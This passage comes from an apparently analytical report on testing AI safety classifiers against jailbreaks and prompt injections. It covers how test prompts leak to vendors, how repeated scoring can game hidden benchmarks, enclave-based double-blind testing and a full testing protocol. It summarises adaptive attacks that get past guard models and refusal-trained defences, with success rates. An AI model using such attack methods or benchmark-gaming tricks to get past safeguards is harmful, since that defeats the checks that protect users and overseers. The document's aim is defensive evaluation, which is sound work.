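Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Each classifier has a skill s, and the difficulty of the images follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Accuracy is then

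Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A new test set changes μ and σ but leaves every classifier's skill as it was. On the transformed scale, new accuracy is therefore a straight-line function of old accuracy, and the ranking stays the same.

Memorisation also need not change a ranking if all the models benefit about equally. Xiao and Cheng ranked 47 public language models on original questions and again on rewrites, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.997. With newly generated questions, which avoid the weakness of rewrites, the correlation was still 0.972. But a model that had deliberately trained on one benchmark's questions fell 17 places when ranked on the rewrites. Safety classifier vendors choose their own training sets, so some classifiers may benefit from memorisation much more than others.

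Models do not always follow such a line. If safety classifiers did, a buyer could choose by seen score alone and the proposed rule would add little. In one exception, Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue images from several hospitals. Models that were right 95% of the time on images from those hospitals were right between about 50% (the rate from guessing) and 95% of the time on images from a new one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy labels and irrelevant features can even reverse the relationship, so that models with higher accuracy on old data do worse on new data. Public attack collections may have both problems, given their disputed labels and telltale formatting.

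In ASVspoof 2015, the relationship held for new attacks that worked like the known ones, but not for S10.

### A mathematical guarantee and its limits

The image results are patterns in data, which may fail on the next dataset. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do on new data. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is

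ε_new(h) ≤ ε_old(h) + ½ d(old, new) + λ.

Here h is the classifier, and ε_old and ε_new are its error rates on old and new data, counting both missed attacks and false positives. Two classifiers that the training method could produce may disagree at different rates on the old and new data. The distance d is defined so that ½ d is the largest such difference for any pair. λ is the lowest sum of old and new error rates that any single classifier of this type could achieve. If λ is large, no such classifier handles both kinds of data well.

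The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the classifier that achieves λ.

1. On new data, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. So ε_new(h) is at most ε_new(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on new data.
2. By the definition of d, they disagree on new data at most ½ d more often than on old data.
3. On old data, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most ε_old(h) + ε_old(h*).

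Adding these up gives the result, since ε_old(h*) + ε_new(h*) is λ.

If a classifier has a 10% error rate on old data, ½ d is 0.20 and λ is 0.05, its error rate on new data is at most 35%. A tester can estimate d without labels by training a second classifier to tell old prompts from new ones. But if the second classifier is right 95% of the time on equal numbers of each, ½ d is about 0.9 or more. The limit on the first classifier's error rate is then at least 100%, which doesn't rule out any error rate.

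The theorem also takes the new population as given and assumes that the tester can sample from it, but an attacker chooses that population after the vendor has finished the classifier. Suppose the classifier misses only one harmful prompt in a million. An attacker who finds that prompt can send it every time, making the error rate on the new population 100%. The inequality still holds because the distance to this population is large enough to allow that error rate, but a tester who had measured only the distance to last month's attacks would have had no warning. Miller and colleagues' theoretical explanation for the lines between image scores also assumes that the change in the data does not depend on the models under test, and they note that an adversary who knows the models can destroy the pattern.

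### From test scores to successful attacks

When attackers don't adapt, a simple average turns the two scores into a forecast. Let q be the share of attacks that are new to the classifier. Then

expected detection = (1 − q) × seen score + q × unseen score = seen score − q × gap.

A classifier that detects 90% of seen attacks and 35% of unseen ones has an expected detection rate of 84.5% if a tenth of the attacks are new and 62.5% if half are. The gap determines how quickly detection falls as attackers change their methods, but not the rate it falls from, as a comparison of three invented classifiers with the same false positive rate shows.

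| Classifier | Seen | Unseen | Gap in points | Expected, 10% new | Expected, 50% new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 35% | 55 | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| B | 80% | 60% | 20 | 78.0% | 70.0% |
| C | 60% | 55% | 5 | 59.5% | 57.5% |

Classifier A is best if fewer than about 29% of the attacks are new, and B is best above that. Classifier C has the smallest gap but is never the best choice. The forecast also depends on how many attacks will be new and whether those will resemble the ones in the unseen test, and a vendor can't measure either in advance.

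A forecast of detection per attempt can still greatly understate the risk from one persistent attacker. If a classifier has a 90% chance of detecting each attempt, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. This holds even if the classifier has no gap between seen and unseen attacks. To keep the chance below 10%, it would have to detect about 99% of attempts.

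Real tries are not independent. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reports that the particular harmful request accounted for 69% of the variation in whether an attack succeeded in the main experiment. If 10% of requests always got through and the rest never did, ten tries at the same request would succeed 10% of the time, not the 65% expected if the tries were independent. But an attacker who learns from each failure could do better than 65%.

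### Rankings that changed with the attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed also show that a result on one attack family may reveal little about another. They protected an open language model, Vicuna-7B, with one defence at a time and attacked it with two adaptive methods. One was a genetic search that recombined ready-made sentences, and the other used a language model to rewrite its own attempts. The table shows attack success over 300 attempts for four of their eight conditions.

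| Defence | Genetic search | Language model attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |
| Majority vote over altered copies of the prompt | 65% | 19% |
| System prompt that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% |

The guard model was by far the best defence against the genetic search, but the system prompt was better against the language model attacker. The genetic search had a median budget of 720 candidate prompts per request, compared with 24 for the language model attacker. The smaller budget may explain why the language model attacker did worse against most defences, but it can't explain why that attacker did better against the guard model.

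Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that about 81% of the language model's attacks still failed against the guard model. But 78% failed with no defence, so the guard model had little measurable effect on this attacker. The comparison is slightly unfair to the defences, because searches against them started from prompts that already worked on the unprotected model. The guard model's small effect was not apparent from earlier tests, in which it blocked 98% of plain harmful requests, 98% of requests with a known attack string attached and 96% of the genetic search's prompts. A vendor could have published those figures as evidence of almost no gap.

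Rankings can also change between fixed and adaptive tests. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compares two ways of training a language model to ignore prompt injections. BCT trains the model to give the same output with and without the injection, and ACT trains it to have the same internal activations. On the model GPT-OSS-20B, fixed attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time against BCT and 29.6% against ACT. Adaptive attacks succeeded 57.4% of the time against BCT and 37.0% against ACT.

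This example has weaknesses. Both defences are retrained models, not classifiers. The fixed and adaptive figures come from different benchmarks, so the change of task may have contributed to the reversal. The main adaptive measure also counts an attack as successful if any of eight tries works, which would raise both figures. But eight independent tries at the fixed rates would give about 30% for BCT and 94% for ACT, the opposite of the order Shah and colleagues found. On another model, Gemma-4-E4B-it, fixed attacks almost never succeeded against either defence, yet neither withstood the adaptive attacker.

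Both studies compare one laboratory test with another, so they can't show how well a score on unseen attacks predicts failures in use. Measuring that would require publishing the seen and unseen scores of several classifiers, leaving the classifiers unchanged for some months, and then checking random samples of their traffic for missed attacks. A vendor's own figures may be a poor guide to performance in use. Cai and colleagues cite a study which found that a sepsis prediction model used at hundreds of US hospitals performed substantially worse in practice than its vendor had claimed.

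### Which number to use for which decision

A buyer choosing between products should compare their unseen scores at the same false positive rate, preferably on several attack families. Each product's lowest score matters more than its average, since attackers can repeat whatever works. A low unseen score is good reason to reject a product if the buyer expects attacks of that kind, but a high score is weaker evidence for choosing it, as the guard model in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment shows.

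The seen score is more useful to an operator who mainly faces recycled public jailbreaks, or who wants to know whether an update fixed a known problem without undoing earlier fixes. An operator who wants to forecast the detection rate on a mix of seen and unseen attacks needs both scores and an estimate of what share of attacks will be new.

The gap is mainly useful to developers. If it is much larger than the gap of a reference classifier trained on neither set, the developer should look for memorised test prompts and missing kinds of training data. If the two gaps are about equal, the unseen prompts are probably just harder. Buyers should not rank products by the gap, because that would put Classifier C first.

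None of the three numbers is enough for an operator that can't tolerate a single successful attack. That operator needs adaptive test results and defences that still work after the classifier fails.

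## How to build a test set that vendors cannot train on

An unseen score is meaningful only if the vendor had no direct or indirect access to the test prompts before the test. Prompts can reach a vendor by at least five routes, and most safeguards block only one or two of them. Even a set that never leaks can give misleading scores if a vendor takes the test many times or the prompts are too similar.

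### How hidden prompts leak

The most familiar way for test items to get into training data is through publication. In 2021 OpenAI published GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems that became a standard test for language models. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned 1,205 new problems of the same kind, called GSM1k, and kept them private. Accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8k, though the best models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the GSM8k problems tended to have larger drops (a rank correlation of 0.6), which suggests that some models had partly memorised those problems.

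When a tester sends prompts to a vendor's servers, the vendor may log them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Companies that ran their own models could keep every prompt those models received, while developers whose models ran on someone else's servers could often request only 20% of the data. Old prompts were useful because some were sent again later. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025.

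To estimate how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model. On a test made from Arena prompts, the version trained without Arena data beat a rival model 23.5% of the time, and the version trained with 70% Arena data beat it 49.9% of the time. Scores on a general knowledge test did not improve. The experiment shows what a company could gain from logged prompts, but it doesn't show that any company used them this way. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

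Logging is a greater risk to a test set when the system being tested is a safety classifier, because some operators collect suspicious prompts for retraining. Sangfor's system, for example, alerts staff once it has 30 similar conversations of an unfamiliar kind, so a tester who sent it 30 prompts from a new attack family might trigger an update against that family.

Repeated scoring gives a vendor information even if it never sees a prompt. Chatbot Arena let some companies test several private versions of a model and publish only the one they preferred. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4. They also entered one of their own models twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

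A vendor that pays for a test may also get to see it. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems, owns them and has the solutions to all but 50. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know this. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* reproduces a statement in which Epoch AI described a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material. Epoch AI does not accuse OpenAI of breaking the agreement, but outsiders can't check whether OpenAI has kept it.

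For the other 50 problems, OpenAI receives the questions without the answers. Withholding the answers would do little to protect a test of safety classifiers, because a vendor that sees a list of jailbreaks can guess that the correct label is "harmful".

Finally, a vendor can train on attacks that closely resemble the hidden prompts without obtaining any of them. *SusFactor* (Silverstein, Golub and colleagues) describes a small classifier that the security company 0DIN trained on public data and 3,426 attacks from its bug bounty. It missed 12.1% of the attacks in JailbreakBench, while a version trained without the bounty attacks missed 77.5%. The full version also flagged more harmless prompts (9.0% versus 1.0%), but its AUC was much higher (0.954 versus 0.733), so the threshold alone can't explain the difference in missed attacks.

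The researchers checked the training data for copied text and found no JailbreakBench prompts. They conclude that the bounty supplies novel attack patterns, but a likelier explanation is that similar tools produced both the training attacks and the test attacks. Leaving out the bounty data hurt performance most on attacks from GCG, which dates from 2023, and a related method. The bounty data itself includes GCG-style attacks. JailbreakBench is public, but a hidden test set has the same weakness if testers build it with attack software that vendors can also run. Contractors who write prompts for both testers and vendors pose a similar risk, because they may reuse tricks without copying any text.

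### What the usual safeguards miss

The simplest protection is to freeze the classifier before anyone writes the attacks, as AV-Comparatives did with antivirus products. The tester also has to confirm that the frozen version is the one under test. Singh and colleagues point out that there was no guarantee the version on Chatbot Arena's leaderboard was the one customers could use. If the classifier runs on the vendor's servers, a tester can send the same harmless prompts before and after the test and check that the scores have not changed. This would reveal most updates, but not a server that treats the tester's account differently.

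When independent authors write the test attacks, the vendor can't choose attacks that its product already catches, but the authors may still draw on the same public collections and tools as the vendor. Using several suppliers reduces the effect of any one author's habits. Asking for the template behind each prompt also reduces it, because the tester can then find prompts that differ only in a few words.

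The nonprofit consortium MLCommons did both for its chatbot safety benchmark. *AILuminate* (2025) describes how three outside suppliers wrote 24,000 English prompts in 12 hazard categories, sometimes using templates. The prompts were split randomly into a practice set and an official set of 12,000 each. Anyone can download a tenth of the practice set, and developers can request the rest. MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret and lets developers publish only official results under its name. It also hides the models that grade the chatbots' answers, because a developer could otherwise use them as a guardrail and get a perfect score even if the system wasn't safe.

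Developers can use the practice set to learn what the test requires. Comparing the two scores can also reveal cheating, since a developer that trained on the practice prompts should do better on those than on the official ones. But both sets come from the same pool, so the official prompts are hidden and yet not new in kind. They count as seen attacks for a developer that trained on the practice set. In *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, MLCommons asks developers not to do this, but it can't stop them. AILuminate also grades guardrails only as part of a chatbot.

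Some vendors run private test sets. Lakera, which sells the detector Lakera Guard, maintains the PINT benchmark of 3,007 English inputs. It keeps the inputs private and promises never to train Lakera Guard directly on them. However, some of the attacks come from Lakera's database. If Lakera Guard was trained on other attacks from that database, PINT measures its performance on seen attacks, but possibly measures competitors' performance on unseen ones. Lakera could also keep its promise while using PINT scores to choose between versions of the product. Still, Lakera reasonably complains in *Assessing GenAI Security Solutions in the Wild with PINT* that developers have overfitted to every public benchmark for prompt injection.

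A published hash can prove that a tester didn't change the set after seeing the results. A hash function turns a file into a short string, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different string. Before the test, the tester publishes

h = H(r, prompts and labels),

where H is the hash function and r is a long random number. When the tester later releases the file and r, anyone can recompute h. Without r, someone who suspected that a small file contained a particular prompt could test the guess. The hash doesn't prove that the prompts were secret, new or correctly labelled. A dishonest tester could also publish hashes of ten sets and later reveal only the most flattering one, so the tester must state in advance which hash belongs to which test.

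Replacing test prompts limits how long a leak matters. MLCommons (2026) plans to replace AILuminate prompts when measurements show that they no longer distinguish between systems or that nearly every system passes them. It has reserve prompts ready and will record who wrote each prompt, when and why. Under BenchRisk, a framework for judging benchmarks, the median longevity score for 26 benchmarks was 5 out of 100, and AILuminate scored 75.

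This kind of rotation happens only after a leak has raised scores. It can also widen the gap even if no classifier has changed, because removing easy prompts from only the unseen set makes that set harder. The tester should therefore apply the same removal rule to both sets and keep some old prompts in each new edition so that scores can be compared across editions.

No-logging contracts bar the vendor from storing test prompts on its servers. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) notes that these contracts were the main protection for outside test prompts until recently. But they work only if no part of the vendor's system stores the prompts, including its abuse monitoring and backups, and an outsider can't verify that. MLCommons needs special agreements with vendors for a different reason, because thousands of harmful prompts from an ordinary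 account would trigger their abuse detection. These agreements also let the vendor identify the test traffic.

### Running the classifier where the vendor cannot look

A tester can run a publicly downloadable classifier on a private machine, so the vendor never receives the prompts. Vendors of closed products rarely agree to hand over their models. For these products, the tester can use a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the company operating the machine can't read the contents.

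Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the process for language models, and the same steps would work for a classifier:

1. One party starts an enclave on a cloud computer.
2. The chip produces a signed hash of all the software running in the enclave.
3. The vendor and the tester each compare it with the hash of the software they agreed to use.
4. The vendor uploads its model and the tester uploads its prompts, both encrypted.
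5. Each approves the other's code. Either may hide parts of its code if the enclave confirms that those parts use only approved functions that can't send data out.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the parties agreed should have them, and shuts down.

In a 2026 pilot, the nonprofit AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on AILuminate reserve prompts that no model had processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither tester could see the model, and Google couldn't see the prompts or the responses. OpenMined, which makes PySyft, had tried the method with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute in 2024, but only with public material.

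The pilot still required considerable trust in Google. An enclave protects its users unless the cloud operator and the chip maker collude against them, and Google was both the cloud operator and the owner of the model under test. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, acknowledge three further gaps. AVERI couldn't inspect some proprietary code, outsiders couldn't rebuild part of the system software to check its hash, and Google's own services signed and verified the report on what was running. Running the test on another company's cloud would remove some of this dependence.

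Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. They cite a computing overhead of less than 5%. They expect difficulty with models too large for one machine, but many safety classifiers, such as 0DIN's with 560 million parameters, would fit easily. A probe is harder to test this way because it needs the whole language model whose activations it reads.

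An enclave stops the vendor from logging prompts, but it still releases a score, so it doesn't prevent repeated scoring.

### What happens when a vendor takes the test many times

Suppose a vendor makes 100 variants of a classifier, each with a true detection rate of 80%, and tests them all on the same 200 attacks. Each score will differ from 80% by chance, with a standard deviation of

σ = √( p(1 − p)/n ) = √( 0.8 × 0.2/200 ) = 2.8 points.

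The highest of 100 independent draws from a bell curve averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The best variant will therefore score about 87%, a gain of 7 points from luck. The table gives the average gain for other numbers of variants and attacks.

| Variants tested | Gain with 200 attacks | Gain with 1,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 points | 1.9 points |
| 100 | 7.1 points | 3.2 points |
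| 1,000 | 9.2 points | 4.1 points |

Real variants of one classifier tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the gain from picking the one with the best score. If the variants' scores had a correlation of 0.5, picking the best of 100 would add about 5 points on a test of 200 attacks. A vendor that picks its product this way reports an unseen score that is too high and a gap between seen and unseen scores that is too small, even if it never saw the test prompts. Testing the chosen variant once on fresh attacks removes the error.

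A vendor that uses each score to decide what to try next can do much more damage. Consider a hidden set of 200 prompts, harmful and harmless, and a vendor that submits 200 fake classifiers. Each fake labels a prompt by a coin flip that depends only on the prompt's text, so it always gives the same prompt the same label. Some fakes score slightly above 50% by chance, and others slightly below. The vendor reverses the labels of those below 50% and lets all 200 vote. Each one is now slightly better than chance on these particular prompts, and the votes add up. With k fakes and n prompts, the combined accuracy is about

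Φ( 0.8 √(k/n) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 200 of each, this is 79%. On any other prompts the combination would still be right only half the time.

Blum and Hardt (2015) described an attack of this kind in *The Ladder* and proposed a simple defence. The organiser announces a new score only if it beats the vendor's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. This hides small differences due to luck, so the vendor learns very little from the fakes.

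Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed another method in *The reusable holdout*, which compares each score on the hidden data with the score on the training data. If the two are close, it returns the training score, so the vendor learns almost nothing new about the hidden data. Otherwise it returns the hidden score with random noise added, and it does this only a limited number of times. The method would suit a pair of sets like AILuminate's, which should give similar scores, but it is a poor fit for a seen and an unseen set, because those scores are expected to differ and it would soon reach its limit.

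Giving less detailed results also helps. If each test can return only G different results and a vendor takes t tests, the results can lead it to at most Gᵗ different final classifiers. It follows from a standard inequality that, with 95% confidence, the final classifier's score on n independent prompts is within

√( (t ln G + 3.7) / 2n )

of its true value. For ten tests that each return one of five grades, this is 2.9 points with 12,000 prompts. If each test instead returned the exact number of correct answers, it would be 6.4 points. With only 200 prompts and five grades, it is 22 points, so a small set can't safely support ten tests even if the vendor learns only a grade. These are worst-case limits, and honest vendors would usually cause much smaller errors.

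### How many prompts are enough

Both of the detection rates behind a gap are uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about

n = 7.85 × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

attacks in each set. For 90% and 80%, this is 7.85 × 0.25/0.01, or about 200. Telling 90% from 85% takes about 680.

The formula assumes that the prompts are independent, which is rarely true of attacks. Authors often write one template and insert different requests into it, and a classifier that catches one version tends to catch the rest. If each template produces m prompts and the results within a template have a correlation of ρ, then n prompts are worth only

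n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 200 prompts from 20 templates with a correlation of 0.5, this is 200/5.5, or about 36. With two such sets, a tester would detect a true 10-point gap less than a quarter of the time.

Adding more prompts from the same templates hardly helps. With this correlation, 20 templates can never give more precision than 20/0.5, or 40, independent prompts, however many prompts each template produces. To match 200 independent prompts, a test would need 110 templates with ten prompts each, or 200 templates with one prompt each. A report that gives only the number of prompts can therefore make a test look far more precise than it is.

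The same problem arises with whole attack techniques. Waibl and colleagues made 6,406 new jailbreaks with 13 techniques. If results within a technique also had a correlation of 0.5, the set would provide roughly as much evidence about new techniques as 26 independent prompts. The true correlation is unknown but may be high, since Prompt Guard 2 caught most of the role-play prompts and none of the encoded ones. The set is still very informative about those 13 techniques.

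Harmless prompts need a larger sample because false positive rates are smaller. With 200 prompts and a 1% false positive rate, a tester expects only two false positives, and one more or one fewer changes the estimate by half. With 2,000 prompts, the tester expects 20, and if 20 occur, the true rate is probably between 0.6% and 1.5%.

### Checking a test that nobody can see

Keeping a test set private also makes its errors harder for outsiders to find. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath after finding errors in many of the problems, nearly all of which were private. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the total. Research-level mathematics is unusually easy to get wrong, and public problems might have contained as many errors at first. But outsiders could read only 12 of the problems, so they had little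 chance of finding the errors.

Labelling errors can create a false gap between seen and unseen performance. If 10% of the "harmful" prompts in an unseen set are harmless and the seen set has no errors, a perfect classifier would appear to detect 100% of seen attacks and 90% of unseen ones. Several of Young's examples have debatable labels, which readers can challenge only because Young published the examples.

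In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend keeping the questions private but publishing the test's design, including what it measures and the evidence for that. They compare this to the SAT, the American college entrance exam, whose publisher keeps current questions secret but releases specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. They add that an AI test needs stricter secrecy than an exam for people, because students forget most questions but a vendor's server can store every one.

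Publishing the test set's design would let outsiders object to an unsuitable definition of harm or a poor choice of attack families. It would not have exposed the errors in FrontierMath, because those were in individual problems. Finding errors like these requires someone other than the author to read the prompts.

GSM1k shows how a tester can do much of this privately. Zhang, Da and colleagues had a second person solve each problem without seeing the author's answer and discarded the problem if the two disagreed. Only 1,419 of 2,108 problems passed. The team then checked whether the new problems were as hard as the old ones:

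- People who tried to pick out one new problem from among four old ones succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.
- People given 15 minutes solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones.
- Two language models trained only on data from before 2021, which can't have included GSM8k, did about equally well on both sets.

A tester of safety classifiers could copy all three checks, but the check with uncontaminated models matters most, because how quickly a person can label a prompt is a poor guide to how hard it is for a classifier. AI systems can also help find wrong labels. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes an AI-assisted review that flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems before the June update. Running such a review with a model on another company's servers risks leaking the prompts, so a downloadable model on a private machine is safer.

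Outsiders can still inspect a sample. A small panel that signs a confidentiality agreement could label 100 randomly chosen prompts, and the tester could publish how often the panel disagreed with the official labels. Once the tester retires a set, anyone else with a good reason can check the rest. Zhang, Da and colleagues promised to release GSM1k, a set of arithmetic problems, by June 2025, or sooner if three unrelated open models reached 95% accuracy. Working jailbreaks are riskier to publish, so the tester should share the most dangerous ones only with vetted researchers.

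### A complete protocol

The following protocol combines these safeguards. The tester is an organisation that neither sells a classifier nor accepts payment that depends on the result.

1. Publish the design. The tester publishes the definition of harm, the number of prompts, a false positive budget of 1% and the method of analysis. It keeps the choice of new attack families secret for now.
2. Freeze the classifier. The vendor fixes one version, publishes its hash and declares which attack families and datasets it used for training or tuning, including data from contractors and bug bounties. A false declaration could still turn a seen attack into an "unseen" one.
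3. Write the attacks. At least two suppliers that don't work for the vendor write attacks from five families absent from its declaration. At least one family should use a mechanism that the suppliers invented for the test, because a vendor can't have trained on it secretly. Every prompt has its own template. The tester needs 400 attacks for the test and 200 in reserve, and should order about 1,050, since GSM1k kept only 57% of its original problems.
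4. Build the other sets. The tester draws 400 seen attacks from the vendor's declared sources, using versions kept out of training where these exist and removing near-duplicates. It also collects 4,000 ordinary harmless prompts from real users who have agreed to this, and writes 400 harmless prompts in the same unusual formats as the new attacks.
5. Check the labels. Two people label each prompt without seeing the author's label, and the tester discards any prompt on which they disagree. An outside panel then labels a random 100.
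6. Measure the difficulty. The tester runs both attack sets through several reference classifiers that trained on neither. Their average gap estimates how much harder the unseen attacks are.
7. Commit to the sets. The tester divides the unseen attacks at random into test and reserve prompts, then publishes a hash of every set with its labels.
8. Run the test once. The classifier runs on the tester's machine or in an enclave on a cloud that the vendor doesn't own. If the vendor allows neither, the tester uses the vendor's servers under a no-logging contract, says so in the results and never uses those prompts again. Half of the ordinary harmless prompts set the threshold, and the other half measure the false positive rate.
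9. Publish the result, whatever it is. The report gives both detection rates at that threshold, the rate for each new family and the false positive rates on ordinary and unusual harmless prompts. It also gives the reference classifiers' gap, the panel's disagreement rate, the number of times the vendor has taken the test and who paid for it. The tester calculates margins of error by resampling whole templates, in case some prompts in the seen set share one. The vendor receives no list of the prompts it missed.
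10. Look for leaks. When the vendor submits a new version, the tester runs it on both the used attacks and the 200 in reserve. If it does much better on the used ones, they have probably leaked, and the tester discards that score. The reserve prompts can serve for this check only once if they had to pass through the vendor's servers.
11. Retire the set. After a year or three tests, whichever comes first, the tester releases the prompts, the labels and the random numbers behind the hashes, with the most dangerous prompts going only to vetted researchers. From then on these are seen attacks, and the next test starts again with new families.

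## What is disclosed now and whether the rule could work

This protocol requires a vendor to declare what it trained its classifier on and let someone else run the test. Developers often describe their training data too briefly for anyone to tell which attacks it included. The largest AI companies only began giving outside evaluators extensive access in autumn 2026.

### What developers publish

*TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of reasoning models, lists the data behind the guard models it covers. The table shows six of them.

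| Guard model | Built on | Training data | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | Llama 4 | In-house | Not listed |
| GPTSafeGuard (OpenAI) | GPT-OSS | In-house | Not listed |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | Qwen3 | In-house | 1.19 million |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | Gemma 2 | HH-RLHF and in-house | 10,500 |
| WildGuard (Allen AI) | Mistral v0.3 | WildGuardTrain | 86,759 |
| NemotronGuard (NVIDIA) | Llama 3.1 | Nemotron-Safety-Guard-Dataset-v3 | 514,617 |

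An outsider can look for a particular jailbreak in a named dataset such as HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations from Anthropic, but not in one that the vendor describes only as "in-house". Researchers compiled this list, not the vendors, so a missing number may mean only that the researchers couldn't find it.

Even a vendor may not know everything its classifier was trained on. Allen AI built WildGuard on a model from Mistral, and NVIDIA built its guard on one from Meta. Either could truthfully declare that an attack family was absent from its own training data, even if the underlying model had been trained on many examples of it.

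The scores are as hard to compare as the training data, because developers report different things.

| Classifier | Published result | Kind of attack | Harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Average F1 of 90.0 on seven sets of English prompts | Fixed, not labelled seen or unseen | No separate rate |
| Anthropic's repaired Fable 5 classifier | Over 99% detection | Seen | More than before, no figure |
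| Anthropic's production system with probe | One high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts | Adaptive | 0.05% |
| Sangfor's guardrail, gambling | 42.6% detection in March, 98.9% after the update | Unseen, then seen | 17.8%, then 1.5% |
| 0DIN's classifier | 87.9% detection on JailbreakBench | Unseen dataset, similar attacks in training | 9.0% |

Sangfor's figures come closest to meeting the proposed rule, but its two detection rates are for different versions of the guardrail. Every other row lacks a detection rate for seen attacks, unseen attacks, or both.

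Alibaba's Qwen Team describes its work in detail in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). Language models wrote many of the training prompts from examples and keywords for each kind of harm. They also wrote pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with similar wording, so that the classifier wouldn't learn to react to the wording alone. But the team does not label its test sets as seen or unseen, and its headline average depends on a choice that an operator couldn't make.

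Qwen3Guard's middle label, "Controversial", counts as harmful in strict mode and as harmless in loose mode. For its average, the team used whichever mode scored higher on each test set, as it explains in a note. The single-mode averages below are calculated from the team's published scores.

| Classifier and mode | Average F1, seven sets of English prompts |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B, better mode for each set | 90.0 |
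| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | 87.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose throughout | 86.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict throughout | 86.2 |

With either mode alone, Qwen3Guard would have ranked just behind PolyGuard, an earlier guard model. The team argues that different modes suit different test sets because the sets follow different safety policies. This is reasonable, and an operator that knows its own policy can choose a mode to match. But the operator has to choose before the attacks arrive, without the scores the team had when it chose. The choice mattered much less when the classifier judged responses instead of prompts. Strict mode alone averaged 83.6 on responses, and the published figure was 83.9.

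In the same tables, classifiers seem to do well on test sets made by their own developers. NVIDIA's guard had the highest prompt and response scores of any full-text classifier on Aegis 2.0, which comes from the same researchers. But on HarmBench prompts it scored 75.2, compared with 98.9 for WildGuard. On PolST, the Qwen team's own set of politically sensitive prompts, Qwen3Guard-8B scored 88.6 in strict mode, while the other developers' models scored between 5.7 and 48.3. Flagging every prompt would have scored about 76, because 862 of the 1,412 are harmful. The other models probably follow different policies, so their PolST scores are weak evidence of how well they handle new attacks.

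Vendors' comparisons can also contradict each other. Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) reports that its model beat Llama Guard by 10.8 points on public test sets, but in the Qwen team's tables, Llama Guard 3 has an average F1 of 79.4 on English prompts and ShieldGemma-9B has 70.4. Both results may be correct. Google measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers every threshold, while F1 depends on one. The Qwen team may also have tested a later version of Llama Guard.

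*Granite Guardian* (2024) says users of IBM's guard models can set their own thresholds on the model's estimate of risk. A published detection rate would be of little use to them unless IBM also gave the threshold used to measure it. The paper also warns that adversarial attacks may lead to unexpected or harmful outputs.

### What official bodies recommend

Official guidance on AI testing is growing, but much of it covers other kinds of test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide in January 2026 for people who test language models and agents. The guide covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. Vendors could apply much of it when testing a safety classifier on a fixed set of prompts. The guide is voluntary, and NIST plans to cover other types of evaluation later.

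In a separate publication, AI 800-3, NIST recommends calculating the uncertainty in a benchmark score with generalised linear mixed models, which can allow for some questions being harder than others. NIST demonstrates the method on 22 language models and three benchmarks. The method could also help with attack sets in which many prompts share a template.

NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice guide in July that explicitly leaves out safeguard testing, in which testers look for ways past a system's defences. The guide also leaves out the interpretation of results, where readers most need to know whether the attacks were seen or unseen.

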